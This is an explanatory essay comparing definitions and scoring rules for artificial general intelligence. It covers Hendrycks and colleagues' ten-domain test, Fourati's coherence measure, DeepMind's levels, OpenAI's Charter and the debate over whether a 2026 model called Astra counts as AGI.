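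In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) consider long-term memory perhaps the most serious gap in current AI. They say a system that scored 90 per cent overall on their test of general intelligence, but zero for storing new memories, would have a form of amnesia that severely limited what it could do.

A person's abilities can also be uneven. In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy, and afterwards Molaison could form almost no lasting memories of new facts or events. He could hold a conversation but soon forgot it, and he needed care for the rest of his life. Yet he scored an above-average 112 on an IQ test in 1955.

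Whether Molaison still had general intelligence depends on the definition. He could reason about a problem in front of him as well as most people, but he could not have organised the decoration of a bathroom. If general intelligence is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, the operation took away much of it. The case supports the view that a single gap in ability can limit nearly everything else, though it also shows that someone with such a gap can still reason well.

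Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that memory limits AI systems in a similar way. Business Standard explains that the standard harness, which gave the lower score, deletes Astra's reasoning after every move, while the other keeps it for later moves. Poor memory therefore lowered Astra's score on puzzles that might seem to test only reasoning.

The higher score also shows that software can sometimes make up for the gap. Hendrycks and colleagues are wary of such workarounds, which they call "capability contortions". Developers give a model huge amounts of text because it can't remember what it read before, and connect it to a search engine because it doesn't reliably recall what it learned in training. The model's strengths then mask its weaknesses, which can make it look more general than it is. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rereading everything takes a lot of computation and stops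 working when a task depends on days or weeks of experience.

People also use notes and search engines, so an effective workaround shouldn't disqualify a system. Some people go further and say that current models already have the intelligence for AGI and only need the right software around them. Todd replies that building this software is a large part of the challenge, and that we don't have AGI if nobody has built it yet. That seems right if AGI means a system that can do the work, since employers can't use software that doesn't exist.

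### Ten domains and one score

Hendrycks and colleagues propose the most detailed test for scoring AI against a definition of AGI. They count an AI as AGI if its thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult's. The test covers ten domains from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities, each worth 10 per cent of the marks.

| | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
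| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 scored more than twice as much as GPT-4 overall, but still got zero for storing new memories. The project's website has scores only for these two models. Todd guessed that GPT-5.4 with a good harness would do better, especially on memory, but doubted that it would get full marks in every area. The same is probably true of Astra. GPT-5's 57 per cent is not a measure of what AI can do now.

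The total also depends on how one divides the mind into domains. Three of the ten domains concern memory. If storing and retrieving long-term memories were combined into one domain and given the average of their two marks, GPT-5 would have 55 marks out of 90, or 61 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights would be reasonable and recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total.

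Adding up marks lets strength in one domain make up for weakness in another, but only below the score of 100 that defines AGI. Each domain contributes at most 10 marks, so a system reaches 100 only by getting full marks in all of them. GPT-5 already has full marks for mathematics, so becoming as good as Astra at research problems would not raise its total.

This is a high standard for people too. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a score of 100 represents someone who has mastered everything they test, not just anyone with a college degree. Most people's abilities are uneven, so many well-educated adults would probably fall short in at least one domain.

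### The same scores under different rules

Suppose two AI systems take a test with ten domains, each marked out of 100, where 100 means matching a capable human. System A scores 100 in seven domains and 0 in the other three. System B scores 70 in all ten. Both average 70, so a total like the one Hendrycks and colleagues use doesn't distinguish them.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an ordinary average lets a system look general while it fails completely at something essential. His method raises each score to a power p, averages the results, and raises that average to the power 1/p. When p is 1, this is the ordinary average, and lower values of p give low scores more influence. For scores of 90 and 10, the result is 50 when p is 1, 30 when p is 0 (where a separate formula, the geometric mean, applies), and 18 when p is −1. To get the final score, Fourati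 averages the result over all values of p from −1 to 1.

Under this method, GPT-4's score falls from 27 to 7 and GPT-5's from 58 to 24. His starting figure for GPT-5 is one point higher than the 57 in the table above. System B's score stays at 70, but system A's drops to about 22.

Fourati's scores depend heavily on the tiny number he substitutes for zeros. He replaces them because a single zero would make the result 0 whenever p is 0 or less. His figures match a replacement of one millionth of full marks, which gives GPT-5 a score of 16 when p is 0. A replacement of one hundredth would give it about 39. Both replacements are practically zero as measures of ability, so the choice between them shouldn't change the score this much.

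Fourati also considers what would happen if GPT-5's mark for storing memories rose from 0 to 30 out of 100. Its ordinary average would rise by 3 points, but its score when p is 0 would jump from 16 to about 55. That jump makes sense if poor memory holds back almost everything else. But the formula would produce the same jump if the zero had been for a sense of rhythm, because it penalises every gap equally. The better objection to averages is that some gaps matter far more than others.

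Fourati supports his method by noting that GPT-5's 24 per cent is close to the roughly 18 per cent that its best version scored on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of puzzles. This is weak evidence, because there is no reason to expect a score for ten broad abilities to equal the percentage of puzzles a model solves.

Other definitions depend on how many tasks an AI can do to a set standard. *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, compares AI with people skilled at each task. As Todd describes it, a "competent" AGI does at least as well as the median skilled person on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and an "expert" AGI does as well as the top tenth. These tasks include "metacognitive" ones, which involve thinking about one's own thinking. Todd says that even the paper's 2025 update put current AI at the lower level of "emerging" AGI. The AI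 researcher Geoffrey Hinton has a similar definition but requires a wider range, with AI at least as good as humans at "nearly all" cognitive tasks.

OpenAI's Charter, the company's statement of principles, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", according to Business Standard. This definition puts more weight on tasks that people pay for and doesn't require any particular ability.

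Here is how the two systems do under each rule.

| Rule | System A | System B | Similar definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 70 | 70 | Hendrycks and colleagues' total |
| Lowest score | 0 | 70 | Competence at everything people find easy |
| Average that penalises low scores | 22 | 70 | Fourati |
| Domains with at least 60 | 7 | 10 | DeepMind's levels, with a low standard |
| Domains with at least 80 | 7 | 0 | DeepMind's levels, with a high standard |
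| Share of paid work done as well as a person | Depends on which jobs need the missing abilities | Probably very little | OpenAI's Charter |

Which system passes more domains depends on the pass mark. B passes more than A at a pass mark of 60, but at 80 A still passes seven and B passes none. A definition of general intelligence that requires a high standard on most tasks can therefore favour the more uneven system.

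The economic rule can also favour A. If most paid work needed only A's seven strong domains, and A did slightly better in them than people, it could meet the Charter's definition despite scoring zero in the other three. B would be worse than a capable person at everything, so few employers would choose it on quality alone. But most jobs need several abilities. If every job needed three of the ten domains, with all combinations equally common, A's strong domains would cover only 35 of the 120 combinations, or 29 per cent.

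Hendrycks and colleagues reject economic definitions because a narrow product, such as the iPhone, can be worth a great deal. They also mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft once treated AGI as AI that could make $100 billion in profit. This is a good objection to a profit target, but it is less effective against the Charter's definition, since an iPhone doesn't outperform people at most kinds of work.

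### The claim that human-level intelligence is already here

In February 2026, *Nature* published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary by four researchers at the University of California, San Diego. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answered yes. They start from a common informal definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, and look for both breadth and depth of ability.

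The university's summary, by Johnson, describes three levels of evidence. The lowest is basic literacy and ordinary conversation. The next includes gold-medal performance at olympiads and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and the highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues think the best language models have reached the first two levels, and that few humans reach the third. They argue it is unfair to demand perfection or universal mastery of a machine when no person has either.

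This amounts to counting passes in a broad range of fields, none of which is essential. They treat several well-known weaknesses as irrelevant for the same reason. People have false memories, they say, so a model that makes things up can still be intelligent. They also point out that Stephen Hawking's intelligence didn't depend on his ability to move.

In the comments on the Daily Nous post *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, several philosophers criticised the commentary. Daniel Story pointed out that it defines general intelligence by what humans can do, but then calls it "an anthropocentric bias" to require some of those things, such as controlling a body. This is a real inconsistency, because if human tasks set the standard, there has to be a reason to leave some of them out. Both sides know that a language model has no body, but they disagree about which tasks should count.

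Researchers also disagree about whether language models' need for far more examples than children should count in judging whether they are generally intelligent. Chen and colleagues argue that it shouldn't, because a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good as one who took a year. The two are equally good at chess, but under Chollet's definition the faster learner is more intelligent if both started with the same knowledge and had equally efficient practice each year.

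Tim Maudlin, another philosopher commenting on the article, rejects the approach altogether. Like Ned Block, he uses a huge lookup table to argue that how a system produces its answers matters as well as the answers. If he is right, no rule for combining scores can settle whether a system is generally intelligent.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, make a similar point with an experiment. People and language models often rated the reliability of news sources similarly, but when the evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgement while the models still gave confident answers. They also argue that the commentary relies too much on benchmarks, and that models that do well on tests can fail when conditions change slightly.

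Researchers can test that last claim by giving models new tasks under realistic conditions. Some of the other evidence is less helpful. One example is a forecast that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66 per cent over ten years. This isn't a measurement, and businesses can take years to make good use of a new technology.

*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, criticises the commentary for slipping from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). The difference matters because general intelligence can come in degrees. A system could have quite a lot of it and still fall short of the human level that most definitions of AGI require.

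### What people said about Astra

When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, and left users to decide whether Astra met the definition (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He later wrote that the AGI era was beginning, whether people dated it to Astra, the model before it or the one after, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. That claim is hard to test because it doesn't specify a model. A few days before the release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term" and, at best, "an irrelevant marketing term".

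Brockman's claim is a factual one under the definition in OpenAI's Charter, and there isn't enough evidence for it. Business Standard reports that Astra scored 59.3 per cent on a benchmark of realistic office tasks and 41.4 per cent on one that tests whether it can automate work with several steps. Those results don't compare Astra with human workers or measure its ability to do physical work, which makes up a large part of the economy and which the Charter's wording doesn't exclude.

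On 6 September, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived (The Next Web, *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming*, 2026). He gave no definition this time, but he had made a similar claim in March on Lex Fridman's podcast. Fridman had asked when AI could build a technology company worth $1 billion, and Huang said it already could, adding that Fridman hadn't said the company had to stay that valuable (Fortune, 2026). A test with only one task avoids the problem of combining results from different tasks, but it doesn't measure generality.

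Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, replied that Huang had offered no evidence and no definition. Business Today reports that Marcus set out ten requirements and thought Astra met only one or two. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, analysts at the consultancy Forrester object that several of his requirements look more like superintelligence than AGI, and that he had already helped to write a definition, the one by Hendrycks and colleagues. Marcus and Forrester disagree about what AGI requires, so they could agree about everything Astra can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

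The ARC Prize Foundation was more cautious about its own benchmark. According to Live Science, it thinks even a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not prove AGI, because the puzzles are closed and predictable and lack the complexity of the real world. This factual doubt about how far the result generalises applies to the score of 99.9 per cent as much as to the lower one.

Researchers who helped to popularise the idea of AGI disagree as well. In Musser, *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google says that AI became general when it learned language, and he treats its level of ability as a separate matter. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general though they could barely form a sentence. By this standard, uneven abilities hardly count against a system if people can ask it to do an open-ended range of things.

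Joscha Bach, another researcher Musser interviewed, thinks a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and learn better from less reading. He and Agüera y Arcas could agree on every test result. Ben Goertzel, who has used Astra, says it does only what he could do himself, but faster, and lacks a creative spark. That is a claim about what the model can do, but testing it would be hard without first agreeing on what counts as creative.

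### Jagged AGI

After testing Claude Fable 5.2, Ethan Mollick described it in One Useful Thing as "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI". He defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer. The definition excludes physical work and, he accepts, most jobs, because using a computer is only part of them.

Mollick's definition covers any system that succeeds at most tasks, so a few complete failures wouldn't disqualify Fable. He says "almost" because many tasks contain a part that Fable does much worse than people. The economic study, for example, had a clever design but was far too long. A task often succeeds only if every essential part does. Someone using his definition may therefore accept uneven results across tasks but be much stricter about uneven work within each one.

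His disagreement with anyone who thinks Fable is already AGI is mostly about facts. They could agree on a large sample of computer tasks, have experts and Fable do them, and count how often Fable's work was at least as good as the experts'. They would still have to agree on which faults mattered.

Some people prefer a strict standard for AGI because of what they expect it to do. Todd argues that an AI able to do almost everything a person can would be more like an addition to the workforce than a tool, and might speed up economic growth enormously. He worries that if people say AGI is already here, others will conclude that it was never a big deal. This is a good practical reason for using the term carefully, but it doesn't show that less capable systems lack general intelligence.

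A strict standard has the opposite risk. The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose work Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on, warns that people who wait for an AI that behaves just like a human may be unprepared for one that is superhuman in some areas and poor in others. Such a system could be dangerous without meeting any definition of AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues define separate categories for AI that can attack critical infrastructure, cause a pandemic or carry out AI research by itself, and say some of these could arrive before AGI. According to Fried, Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "critical" for cybersecurity, meaning it could potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.
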